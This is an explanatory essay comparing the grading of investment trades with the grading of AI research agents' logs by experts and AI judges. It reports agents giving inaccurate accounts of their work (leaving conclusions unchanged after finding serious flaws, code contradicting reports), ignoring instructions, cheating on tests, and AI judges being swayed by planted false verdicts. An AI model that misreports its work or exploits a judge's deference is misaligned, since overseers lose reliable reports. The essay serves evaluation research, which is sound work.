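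The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, summarizes a case in which the choice of measure mattered. Some traders buy slowly in the hope that patience will earn them a profit. Measured by implementation shortfall, one such program cost about 2.13% before commissions, which was less than the 2.5% to 3.5% estimated for a conventional program but still not a profit. *Measures of Implicit Trading Costs and Buy-Sell Asymmetry* argues that no single measure suits every purpose. It treats shortfall as a measure of what it costs to carry out an investment strategy, and VWAP as a measure of how well the trader executed the order.

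### Comparing each sale with a random one

Implementation shortfall takes the manager's decision as given. Grading the decision itself requires a benchmark for what else the manager could have done. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) built one for professional stock pickers. The data came from Inalytics, a firm that employs Di Mascio and monitors investment managers for pension funds and other clients. They covered every daily holding and trade in 783 portfolios between 2000 and 2016, including 2.4 million purchases and 2.0 million sales. The average portfolio was worth $573 million and held 78 stocks, typically for more than a year. The managers held little cash and could not borrow, so they usually had to sell one stock to buy another.

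The researchers compared each sale with selling a different stock, picked at random from the same portfolio on the same day. On average, a random pick earns the average return of all the stocks in the portfolio, so the score for a sale is that average minus the later return of the stock sold. A positive score means that the stock sold did worse than the average holding.

Comparing a sale with a market index, the usual benchmark, can give the opposite answer from comparing it with a random sale from the same portfolio. Suppose a manager sells a stock to raise cash, and over the next year that stock rises 8%, the index rises 5% and the average holding rises 11%. The manager gave up three points compared with the index, but gained three compared with a random sale. The random sale is the better benchmark here because the manager could have made it, but could not have sold an index the portfolio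 did not hold.

The researchers scored purchases similarly, by comparing each one with putting the same money into a random stock the manager already owned. They also adjusted for known influences on returns, such as company size. The table gives the average scores in percentage points.

| Time after the trade | Purchases against random purchases | Sales against random sales |
|---|---|---|
| **28 days** | +0.34 | +0.03 |
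| **180 days** | +0.83 | −0.50 |
| **One year** | +1.16 | −0.80 |

The managers bought well but sold badly. They would have done better by 0.8% of the amount sold if they had chosen what to sell at random. The standard error is 0.2 percentage points, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

Akepanidtaworn and colleagues repeated the analysis with variations, such as leaving out stocks that are hard to trade. Across the 11 versions in their main comparison, the one-year loss from selling ranged from 0.49 to 1.04 points. The gain from buying ranged from 0.46 to 1.45 points, and the lowest estimate came from leaving out the smallest 5% of companies. That estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the evidence for bad selling is somewhat firmer than the evidence for good buying. The researchers had no prices from within the trading day, so they could not completely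 rule out that large trades moved prices in ways that distorted the scores.

The researchers think the managers sold badly because they put their effort into buying, though these scores don't show the reason. One manager told them that "selling is simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea." Two further comparisons support this explanation. Managers were over 50% more likely to sell their most extreme recent winners and losers than stocks with unremarkable returns, but they showed almost no such pattern when buying. The one-year loss was 2.2 points in the weeks when a manager's sales were most concentrated in these extremes, compared with 0.28 points, which could be chance, in the weeks when they were least concentrated.

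The other comparison used the days companies announce earnings, when managers have reason to look closely at stocks they already own. Sales of a company's stock on its announcement day scored about 1.5 points better than other sales, while purchases scored about the same as usual. So the managers seem able to sell well when they pay attention. But the standard error of the difference was 0.8 points, and a manager who sells on such a day is also more likely to be reacting to news than raising cash.

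### Why overall returns hid the bad selling

The portfolios beat their indexes by an average of 2.6% a year, so the managers and their clients had little reason to suspect a problem. But a portfolio's return combines the results of buying, selling and holding. As the investment research firm Morningstar points out, a fund that roughly matches its index might be good at buying and bad at selling, the reverse, or average at both. Judging buying and selling separately required a benchmark for each.

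Managers also get little feedback on their sales. A bad purchase stays in the portfolio, where its losses are visible, but a stock leaves the regular reports once the manager sells it. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues interviewed a manager who deleted the names of sold stocks from the firm's research list. Managers seldom bought such stocks back, so they rarely found out what gains they had missed.

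A research agent that drops a hypothesis is in much the same position. The log records the failed experiments when the agent pursues a bad idea, but contains nothing more about a good idea once the agent drops it. A laboratory that graded its agents only by their finished papers could miss a habit of giving up too early, especially if the agents were good at choosing new ideas.

### How much data it takes to tell skill from luck

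Luck largely averages out over two million sales, but a client usually wants to know about one manager. The information ratio is a manager's average annual return above the index, divided by the standard deviation of that annual difference. A manager who beats the index by 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4%, has an information ratio of 0.5.

To check whether such a record could be luck, an analyst calculates a *t*-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error. A value of about 2 is the usual threshold. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so:

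*t* = information ratio × √(number of years)

A manager with a ratio of 0.5 would take 16 years, on average, to reach a *t*-statistic of 2, because 0.5 × √16 = 2. But the results of equally skilled managers would be spread around 2, so about half would still fall short after 16 years. Giving such a manager an 80% chance of passing would take about 32 years. About 23 of every 1,000 managers with no skill would pass by luck.

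The managers in *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* beat their indexes by an average of 2.6% a year with a standard deviation of about 5.7%, a ratio of 0.46. A manager with these average figures would need about 19 years of data to reach a *t*-statistic of 2. The average portfolio in the study had 65 months of data, enough for a *t*-statistic of about 1.1.

An analyst can get an answer sooner by scoring individual trades, because a manager makes many trades in a year. If the average trade beats its benchmark by 0.5% and the standard deviation is 10%, the *t*-statistic after *n* trades is (0.5/10) × √*n*. It reaches 2 after 1,600 trades, which would take eight years for a manager who makes 200 trades a year.

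This calculation assumes that the trades are independent. A manager who sells shares in five oil companies in the same week because of one opinion about the oil price has made closer to one decision than five. If the 1,600 trades came in groups of four that always rose and fell together, they would provide only as much information as 400 independent trades.

The same arithmetic applies to individual managers in the selling study. If the one-year scores of single sales have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible for individual stocks, detecting an average loss of 0.8 points would take (2 × 30/0.8)² ≈ 5,600 independent sales. The average portfolio had about 2,550. The study is good evidence that these managers sold badly as a group, but most of them could not have learned from their own records alone whether they were among the bad sellers.

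Research agents make far fewer decisions than traders. An agent that makes 40 important choices per run would need 40 runs to reach 1,600, even if its edge were as large relative to the noise as in the example above. The choices within a run also depend heavily on one another, since an early mistake affects everything that follows.

### The inquiry into JPMorgan's losses

After a large loss, a firm can't wait for 1,600 trades, so it sets up an inquiry in which people read the records and judge the decisions, much as chart reviewers do. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which managed the bank's own investments, lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank appointed a task force of its own managers, which gave an interim account that July and published its final report in January 2013.

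JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the interim account, drew on interviews, emails, trading histories and risk measures. It describes how the Chief Investment Office tripled the net size of the portfolio between the end of December and the end of March, although it had been told to reduce its risk. The portfolio had no risk limits of its own. In January, the bank approved a new model for estimating how much the portfolio could lose. Errors in setting up the model made the estimates too low, and nobody found the errors until May.

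An inquiry can establish facts like these from a single case, as the surgical department did with the hospital software that dropped orders. The task force's judgments of people's decisions are harder to assess. In early April, after the first losses, the head of the office reviewed the portfolio, and the office estimated that its result for the next quarter would be between a loss of $250 million and a gain of $350 million. The task force called this review "too optimistic in hindsight." It was, but that doesn't show whether the estimate was unreasonable in April. To judge that, a reviewer would need to know what prices and risk figures the office had then and whether they supported such a narrow range. Some of these figures were suspect, because the task force found signs that traders had recorded overly favorable prices for their positions to avoid showing the full losses.

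The inquiry also had no baseline. The same portfolio had made a profit every year from 2007 to 2011, about $2 billion in total, and the task force thought this record might have led the bank to scrutinize it less. The bank's executives may have treated the office much as clients in the experiments treated lucky advisers. A routine review in a profitable year might have found the missing limits before they led to large losses. But the task force focused on the end of 2011 and the first months of 2012. The Big Picture (2013), a finance blog, objected that the problems with the office's risk controls began earlier, and that a broader inquiry might have found failures by the bank's most senior managers.

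Other critics thought the task force was too close to the people it was judging. Its head, Michael Cavanagh, was also co-chief executive of the bank's corporate and investment banking division, according to the witness list in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-96, Volume 1* (2013). Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, complained that the report's views on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched the conclusions Dimon had already reached. But the report did assign Dimon some of the responsibility. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a committee of the board did its own review, with its own lawyers and expert adviser, and agreed with the substance of the report. The board also halved Dimon's pay for the year, to $11.5 million.

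In March 2013 a US Senate subcommittee published a much harsher account of the same events. It concluded that the office had hidden hundreds of millions of dollars of losses, manipulated its models and misinformed investors and regulators, according to the trade newspaper Investment Executive. Both inquiries found problems with the models and recorded prices, but the bank's interim account mostly described errors and weak oversight, while the subcommittee described deception. JPMorgan Chase had warned that others might focus on different facts or draw different conclusions. A second, outside inquiry is therefore useful for the same reason as a second chart reviewer, although two inquiries are too few to measure how often such bodies agree.

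### How much investors and bank examiners disagree

A noise audit measures disagreement within an organization by having many of its staff judge the same case independently and comparing their answers. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Noise* (2021) quotes an example from the book of the same name by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Forty-two experienced investors at one asset management firm read a one-page description of a company, with simplified accounts for three years and projections for two more. Each estimated the fair value of its stock.

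The investors all worked for the same firm and were supposed to use the same valuation methods, but two investors' estimates typically differed by 41% of their average. For example, one might value the stock at $80 and the other at $121. Sibony puts the figure at 44% in the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*.

Disagreement of this size would make it hard for the firm to review its purchases by expert opinion. If the stock had been trading at $100, the investor who valued it at $80 would call a purchase a mistake, and the one who valued it at $121 would call it a bargain. The audit couldn't show whose valuation was more accurate. The investors also had only one page of information and might have agreed more after proper research.

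Kahneman suggests in the same interview that case conferences would be ideal for noise audits, provided everyone recorded a judgment before the discussion.

The noise audit measured disagreement about what a stock was worth, not whether someone had made a good decision. Bank examiners come closer to reviewing decisions, because they inspect a bank's records and rate how well its managers run it. US examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and then give an overall rating.

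*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares federal and state examiners who inspect the same banks at different times. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, the two groups take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule does not depend on how a bank is doing, so neither group should consistently see banks in worse condition. If one group gives lower ratings on average, the difference must come mostly from the examiners.

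In data from 1996 to 2010, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading more often. The two groups differed on all six aspects of the ratings, but most on the quality of management, which leaves examiners the most room for judgment. Medical chart reviewers also agree less when they rely on their own standards than when they apply fixed criteria.

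Agarwal and colleagues also found that states had more bank failures when their examiners were more lenient than federal examiners of the same banks. A bank was also more likely to get into severe trouble later if its state examiners had been especially lenient with it. This suggests that the federal examiners were often right to be stricter, though it doesn't show that every federal downgrade was justified. The state examiners' leniency seems to have come partly from concern for the local economy and partly from a lack of staff and money. They found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

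A laboratory could copy this design for its agents by having its own staff and an outside group take turns grading runs on a fixed schedule. If the schedule were independent of how the runs went, the two groups' average grades over many runs would show whether one group was more lenient, and no run would need to be graded twice. Measuring how often the groups agreed on individual runs would require both to grade the same ones.

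Neither study measured how reliably people review past trades. Measuring this would require several reviewers to grade the same trades independently, with the later prices hidden. A firm could do this with 50 old trades and five reviewers in a few days. Until it does, it has no good reason to assume its reviewers agree more often than physicians do.

### When a benchmark can't replace judgment

Benchmarks work well for stock trades because a manager makes thousands of similar decisions and every alternative has a market price. Many other financial decisions lack these advantages. A firm may buy only a few private companies in a decade, and nobody can look up what the companies it turned down would have earned. Research decisions usually have the same problem. An experiment that an agent chose not to run has no market price, although developers can sometimes estimate its value by rerunning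 the agent from the decision point.

A benchmark also covers only the decisions that the auditor knows to score. Trading records don't show a manager's decision to keep a stock, so the random-sale comparison based on them leaves it out too. Similarly, an automatic comparison of the experiments an agent ran would not reveal that it never considered an obvious alternative, so someone who knows the field has to notice the omission.

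A good score also does not show that the reasoning was sound. A manager might misread a company's accounts, sell the stock for that reason, and then see the price fall because of an unrelated lawsuit. The sale would beat the random benchmark. Over thousands of trades, such luck should average out, and a manager who keeps misreading accounts should end up with a poor score. But a reviewer could not tell from that score that the misreading was the cause, and could learn very little about the manager's thinking from the score on any single trade.

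Firms can get more from a benchmark if they use it to choose which decisions people should review. Suppose a firm finds that its managers' sales do worst in weeks when they are raising cash. It could draw a random sample of those sales, remove the later prices from the records, and have reviewers read the managers' reasons. If most of the reasons given amount to needing the cash, the firm has found a habit it can change, without deciding whether any particular sale was a mistake.

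## How AI research logs are graded now

People who grade research agents have no market prices to use as a benchmark, so in 2026 they mostly relied on expert reviewers, lists of known failures, comparisons with what human researchers did, and measured results. AI models did much of the reading. These methods raise the same questions as a chart review: which cases get graded, what the grader sees, what form the grader fills in, how closely graders agree, and what counts as good.

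### Researchers grade an agent's answer to their own question

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's answer as a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the question. The persona project was one of two such runs. In the other, the agent had to design an alarm for AI models that make predictions from tables of data, such as financial records. It should go off when changes in the data make a model less accurate, but not when the changes are harmless.

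The reviewers filled in the form of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so this was a structured implicit review.

| Item on the form | Persona paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality** (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
| **Clarity** (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| **Significance** (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| **Originality** (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| **Overall** (1–6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| **Reviewer's confidence** (1–5) | 4 | 5 |

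Each paper got only one review, so agreement between reviewers can't be measured. As a rough guide, in 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. Such disagreement matters most for borderline papers. A second reviewer might have scored the agents' originality differently, but probably wouldn't have accepted either paper. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which is enough for rejection without review.

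The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions by their own methods. In the persona review, the reviewer added a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper," though the agent had never seen that paper. The reviewer would have left this comment out of a real review. Stephan Rabanser, who co-wrote the original alarm paper and took part in the reviewing, was also on the core team that designed the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that non-blind review is a problem but consider the papers too poor for blinding to have changed the verdict.

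The reviewers' knowledge did help them judge whether the agents gave up too early. The persona reviewer thought the agent failed to produce the behaviors it was looking for largely because its training datasets were small and partly written by hand. This supports the view that the agent's early test was too weak to justify dropping its main claim.

The alarm project is a less clear case. The agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and Kirgis and colleagues count this as giving up too quickly. But the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, wrote from experience that the signals the agent had tried to read from inside the model don't work. Judged by the result, the agent was right to drop them. A grader who relied on Nguyen's answer might let a hasty decision pass, because that answer doesn't show whether the agent's tests were good enough. Nguyen objected mainly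 to the agent's next step, concluding from a few failed signals that no such signal could work.

The conference form grades the paper, so the team read the logs separately to find out what had gone wrong. They identified five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable paper needs and presented weak null results as findings.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research.
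- They reran individual experiments but never abandoned an approach and started over.
- They managed time and money badly. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration, settled on an approach after five, and used just over a third of its budget for model usage.
- They drifted away from explicit instructions, such as the limit on length.

Deciding that a response was uncreative or that an agent should have started over takes more judgment than checking a page count or a budget. When the team repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they found most of the same failures, including mismanaged money. But where the earlier agent had spent too little, this one spent all $3,000 in just over two days. A category that covers both spending too little and spending too fast will fit many runs that go badly, so finding it in both runs is weak evidence of a shared cause.

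The coauthors disagreed about why the agents failed. The core team blamed a lack of creativity and judgment. Some others blamed failures of reasoning, or "epistemic lock-in," in which an agent commits to an early conclusion and stops questioning it. Before the runs, seven of 12 coauthors had predicted that a lack of creativity and judgment would be the main cause of any failure. Kirgis and colleagues published these predictions, much as an investor might publish a decision journal, so readers can see that the core team's explanation matches what most of these coauthors expected.

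Rereading the logs probably won't settle the dispute, because the agent would stop looking for new approaches under all three explanations. Rerunning the agent from the decision point might settle it. If the agent lacked ideas, a good suggestion should help. If it misjudged the evidence, it should do better once someone tells it how weak its test was. If it was locked into its earlier conclusions, a fresh copy with the same files but without those conclusions should be more willing to reconsider. The agents could have started such copies themselves, but they rarely did so to start over.

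### A list of 45 failures

Two projects are too few to show how common any failure is, but *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs. The researchers wrote 100 tasks based on published research in seven scientific fields and had eight combinations of model and agent software attempt each one. They told the agent what earlier work had established and what remained puzzling, but not what the published study had found. In 70 of the tasks, the agent had no score to measure its progress by, so the researchers graded how rigorous and consistent its work was rather than whether it matched the published answer.

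Experts read complete runs, including the code and data files, and wrote down every failure they saw until they stopped finding new kinds. They sorted the failures into 45 patterns by the research stage where each appeared and its underlying cause. An AI judge then labeled all 800 runs. In 82.5% of them, it found that the agent had identified a serious flaw in its own work but reported the conclusion unchanged. In 72.1%, it found that the code did not do what the report described.

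One of the cases shows how a label can hide the decision that a reviewer needs to examine. An agent had to estimate the physical parameters behind six sets of data, and its score was the average over the six. It did well on four, but a score of −12.1 on another pulled the average far below zero. The agent correctly identified this as the main problem, made one more attempt to fix it, and then spent its remaining effort raising a different score from 0.38 to 0.79. That added only 0.07 to the average, while halving the −12.1 deficit would have added about 1.

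Fei and colleagues call this misallocated effort. But the agent had written that the worst problem was "data-limited," meaning that no method could do much better with the data available. Switching to another problem was sensible if the agent had good grounds for believing this and hasty if it had concluded this from a single failed attempt, and the label alone doesn't show which was the case.

### What agreement after five rounds shows

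Three experts independently labeled 50 of the 800 runs. They compared their labels, then clarified, merged or added categories and repeated the process. After the fifth round, their agreement had a kappa of 0.85, well above the figures for most chart reviews.

A new grader who read the final definitions would share some of this improvement, because the categories are clearer. The rest is specific to these three graders, who discussed what the categories meant after each round and, if they kept returning to the same 50 runs, would also have remembered many of the cases. They stopped refining the definitions once they reached consensus, so the last figure was bound to be high. The same thing may have happened here as with the physicians who discussed charts in pairs, who came to agree much more with their partners but barely more with anyone else.

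To find out how well a new grader would do, researchers would have to give the written definitions to new experts and have them label runs that were not used to write the definitions. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did part of this. The paper classifies what agents do, such as planning or retrieving information. Two of the researchers, who had both helped write the categories, used 30 sentences to clarify the definitions, finalized them, and then independently labeled 20 sentences they had not seen. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.87 for broad types of action.

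Pooling many categories can also raise kappa. Suppose 15 of the 45 failure patterns each occur in 60% of runs and the other 30 each occur in 6%. Two graders who flagged patterns at random at these rates, without reading any runs, would agree on 76% of labels and get a pooled kappa of 0.36, because both would know which failures are common. If the experts' 0.85 comes from pooling all the patterns, part of it may also come from knowing which failures are common. Calculating a separate kappa for each pattern would avoid this.

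Agreement was also uneven. Confirming that a program contradicts a report is relatively easy because both are in the files. Fei and colleagues were less confident about the group of failures covering shallow thinking and the inability to change course. This group includes stopping too early, the charge against the agent that dropped its hypothesis. It also includes the study's most common failure, reporting a conclusion unchanged after finding a serious flaw in it.

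### The judge with files and the judge without

Fei and colleagues compared two AI judges with the experts on the same 50 runs. One judge could open the code, data files and execution logs, and had to support each finding with evidence such as a line number or an exact value. The other read only the transcript, in a single pass.

| | Transcript only | Transcript, code and files |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of the experts' labels it found** | 64% | 81% |
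| **Share of its own labels that the experts shared** | 70% | 85% |
| **Kappa with the experts** | 0.53 | 0.75 |

Fei and colleagues conclude that a judge needs the files. This is plausible, since many of the failures are contradictions between a report and a file. But the better judge also had a detailed form, rules the researchers had drawn from earlier mistakes, and many steps to work in, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the files alone.

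The 0.75 may also be too optimistic for new runs, because the experts had refined the categories on the same 50 runs. The judge's accuracy figures imply that the experts found about 11 of the 45 patterns per run in this set, but the judge found about 16 per run across all 800. The 50 runs may have been better than average, or the judge may have flagged failures more freely in the rest, where people only spot-checked its work. Software sent back the judge's analyses if they lacked coverage or depth, which might encourage a judge to find fault. Testing the judge on runs that experts considered sound would show how often it flagged failures without reason.

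Agreement also falls as labels become finer. The better judge's kappa was 0.83 for four broad root causes and 0.75 for the 45 patterns. In Gao and colleagues' test, kappa fell from 0.87 for 10 broad actions to 0.72 for 46 narrower ones. That test used only 20 sentences, so the drop probably amounts to about three extra disagreements, and the sentences came from research papers, which are tidier than logs. Still, a drop is expected, because people who choose different broad labels can't agree on the narrower labels inside them. People grading a dropped hypothesis can agree more easily on "misread the evidence" than on "ignored the low power of the test," but the second label is more useful to a developer who wants to fix the agent.

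### Choosing a better next step than a researcher

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test of single decisions. The company looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session astray before it recovered. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the session's outcome, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

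Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64%. The judge had access to the outcome, unlike the models making suggestions.

Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison, because it chose moments where the human choice had room for improvement. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. How a model would do on ordinary decisions therefore depends on how common detours are. If one decision in ten is a detour and the rest are strong, a model with these two rates would beat the researcher about 24% of the time. It would win half the time only if about two thirds of decisions were detours.

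Picking detours by how they turned out also brings in some reasonable but unlucky decisions. A researcher might sensibly check the most likely cause of a crash first and find that the cause was something else. This looks like a detour in the record, and a judge who knows the real cause will tend to prefer almost any other suggestion. When the researcher's step led somewhere useful, hindsight biases the judge against the model's suggestion, because the judge can see that the researcher's step succeeded but can't see where the alternative would have led. Hindsight therefore probably raises the 64% and lowers the 20%.

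Anthropic's second test, a check on bias in the judge, shows that the judge doesn't simply prefer whatever an AI wrote, but it can't rule out hindsight bias. Suppose the judge decided 44% of cases purely by how the session ended, and preferred the model's suggestion in 36% of the rest, whether or not the researcher had taken a detour. It would then favor the model in 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.36 = 64% of the detours and 0.56 × 0.36 = 20% of the strong moments, which match the reported figures. This is an extreme case, since the researchers' choices surely differed in quality between the two sets. But hindsight bias is worth testing for, because Yan and colleagues' judge mostly repeated the verdict once it had been told what the verdict was. Anthropic could have a second judge rate the same pairs without seeing how the sessions ended, and compare the figures.

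The improvement from 51% to 64% is more trustworthy than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, so chance could account for much of the difference but probably not all of it. The newer model might also have scored higher because it is better at guessing from the context that something was about to go wrong, or at writing suggestions that another Claude model rates highly.

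### Scoring choices by results or by likeness to published work

Some tests grade research by measured results rather than by opinion. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Performance was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weaker model's own results and those of the stronger model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

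The agents also worked for 800 hours in total, far longer than the two researchers, so the score doesn't show whether they chose better experiments or just ran more. A laboratory could test judgment more directly by having people and models design experiments, running them all with the same coding agent, and comparing how efficiently each designer used computing power. This would separate the decision from its execution, much as Perold's paper portfolio does for a trade.

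Luck would still affect a measure of efficiency. A poor plan can look efficient if the first experiment happens to find the answer, so the comparison would need many tasks. Comparing efficiency also requires someone to judge when two researchers have made the same progress. That is possible when the goal is a better score on some test, but harder when the question is whether to drop a hypothesis, because a researcher who stops early uses less computing power whether or not stopping was right.

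Graders can also check whether an agent's choices match those in published research, which avoids judging how good each choice was. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used 152 papers chosen for talks at ICLR, another large AI conference. The researchers drew up checklists of the choices made in each paper, and an AI judge marked whether an agent had made the same ones. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a fairly old model chosen because its training data predated the papers.

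On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.29 for its best idea on each paper, 0.36 for designing experiments to test the paper's own idea, and 0.65 for writing up the paper's findings. On 20 examples, the checklist scores had rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 with human ratings, somewhat higher than when an AI model gave a single overall rating. The researchers chose the checklist's weights to match human ratings as closely as possible, so agreement may be lower on new examples.

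These scores measure likeness to the original papers rather than quality. A second team of good researchers, given the same reading list, might also have chosen a different problem, and Si and colleagues give no score for such a team. The original papers were all successes, so the answer key includes any gambles that happened to pay off. The shadow evaluations show that likeness doesn't guarantee quality, since both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas but rejected the agents' papers.

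### Testing judges with planted errors

Most of these methods depend on an AI model that reads what an agent did. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also used such models to find agents cheating on tests. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* summarizes advice that CAISI developed with the UK's AI Security Institute and others, which includes validating each tool and revising it repeatedly.

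Agreement with experts is one way to validate a judge, but the experts may be wrong. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) instead tested judges on planted errors. They took logs and reports from agents that search for evidence and write it up, and had a language model insert one small error, such as an unsupported claim or a misread search result, into a copy. Two people checked that each copy contained the intended error and no other major one. The judge scored the original and the copy separately, and passed if it scored the original higher.

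The best judges passed 46% of the tests for reasoning errors, 55% for tool-use errors and 48% for errors in the final report. A judge fails if it prefers the faulty version or if it misses the error and scores both versions equally, so a pass rate near 50% does not necessarily mean it was guessing. The judge Qwen3-32B passed none of the 140 reasoning tests, presumably because it gave most pairs equal scores.

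Wang and colleagues also tested directly whether a form helps, which none of the chart review studies in the earlier sections did. Judges gave either one overall score or separate scores on a form, which the researchers averaged. The judges scored either the whole run or report, or only the part with the error. The table shows the share of tests passed without and with the form.

| What the judge scored | GPT-5.4, without → with | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without → with |
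|---|---|---|
| **Whole run** (reasoning errors) | 23% → 37% | 25% → 24% |
| **Single step of the run** | 56% → 56% | 56% → 55% |
| **Whole report** | 32% → 38% | 13% → 33% |
| **Single passage of the report** | 35% → 55% | 23% → 57% |

The form helped both judges with reports, but it helped with reasoning in only one of four comparisons. Part of the gain may come from averaging several scores, which produces fewer ties than using a single score. The form may therefore have made the scale finer without making the judges more perceptive.

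Scoring one part at a time raised the pass rate in every comparison, but the judge was looking at the step or passage that contained the error. A grader of a real log doesn't know where the error is and has to check every step. The runs in Fei and colleagues' study had 92 steps on average, so a judge that wrongly flagged 2% of sound steps would raise about two false alarms per run. Some errors also can't be seen in a single step. For example, judges were better at noticing that an agent had gone off topic when they saw the whole report.

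These results don't necessarily contradict those of Fei and colleagues, whose judge found 81% of the failures that experts found. The failures in that study arose naturally, and many ran through an entire project, whereas Wang and colleagues deliberately made theirs small and confined them to one place. An abandoned hypothesis could resemble either kind. A grader will easily notice that the agent dropped its main claim, but could miss the number that makes the decision unreasonable, such as the test's 40% chance of detecting an effect, because it may appear in a single line.

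Judges may also detect that a run went wrong without identifying the reason. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, on logs of agents playing text games, shopping and planning trips. The models correctly judged whether the agent could have done better about 94% and 95% of the time. But when they were told which steps the agent had failed at, they chose the right type of failure only 56% and 45% of the time. The first result is less impressive than it sounds because nearly all the logs contained a failure, so a judge could do well by always answering yes.

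### Judges that defer to an earlier verdict

A judge that can run code and open files can still be misled, even though it can check the work for itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models that judged whether agents had completed coding, file, database and web-search tasks. After recording each judge's verdict, they repeated the test with one added sentence, which falsely stated that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. This sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks.

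In one case the agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but failed the run because of the note. In between 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion in its own words, and then deferred to the supposed expert. The smaller models more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. Even a remark from someone who admitted having "only skimmed" the run reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

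In four of the five sets of tasks, notes saying that a run had failed harmed the AI judge's grading more than notes saying that it had succeeded. If a laboratory sends only suspicious runs to an AI judge and tells the judge that they are suspicious, the judge may therefore find fault with more of them than it should. Physicians in a two-stage chart review may be biased in a similar way.

Instructing the judge not to rely on earlier verdicts reduced the harm done by the note. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the note led it to reverse 18% of its correct verdicts without this warning and 5% with it. But the warning also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the judge corrected after seeing the note, from 30% to 12%. For a judge that is right 80% of the time on its own, the note would reduce accuracy to about 72%, and adding the warning would bring it back up to about 78%.

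These tasks had answers that a program could check. Brown and colleagues found fewer reversals when the judge could run tests on the agent's code. Research decisions have no such test, so judges may be easier to sway about them. Nobody has yet run this experiment on research logs.

Research logs often contain earlier verdicts even if nobody adds a note. The agents in the shadow evaluations repeatedly asked AI reviewers for feedback, and the persona agent's log includes a rejection with a score of 3 out of 10. Brown and colleagues found that a false verdict inside the log had roughly half the effect of one in the judge's instructions, which is still enough to matter. Grading of the most common failure in Fei and colleagues' study could also be affected, because that failure depends on the agent having called its own result flawed, and a deferential judge might accept that without checking.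 Whoever prepares a log for grading can remove reviews that arrived after the decision point, but reviews the agent had already read have to stay because they were part of what it knew.

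## A review procedure for agent logs, worked through

Suppose an agent has five days to make a small language model give fewer made-up answers. (The run and its grades are imaginary, but the odds match the earlier example of the dropped hypothesis.) The model makes up answers to 30% of test questions, and the target is 20% or less. The agent first retrains the model on examples of admitting that it doesn't know. After ten hours, it tests the original model on 110 questions and the retrained one on another 110. The original makes up 33 answers and the retrained model makes up 29, a difference that could easily be chance, so the agent abandons retraining. It spends the remaining 110 hours rewriting the model's instructions, and the final rate of made-up answers is 19%.

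A test of this size would detect a fall from 30% to 20% only about 40% of the time. A test with 400 questions for each model would have detected it about 90% of the time, and the agent could have run that test in six hours. If retraining started with a 30% chance of working, it still had about a 21% chance when the agent dropped it. The run met its target anyway, so a laboratory that looked only at results would never examine this decision.

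### Choosing the decisions to grade

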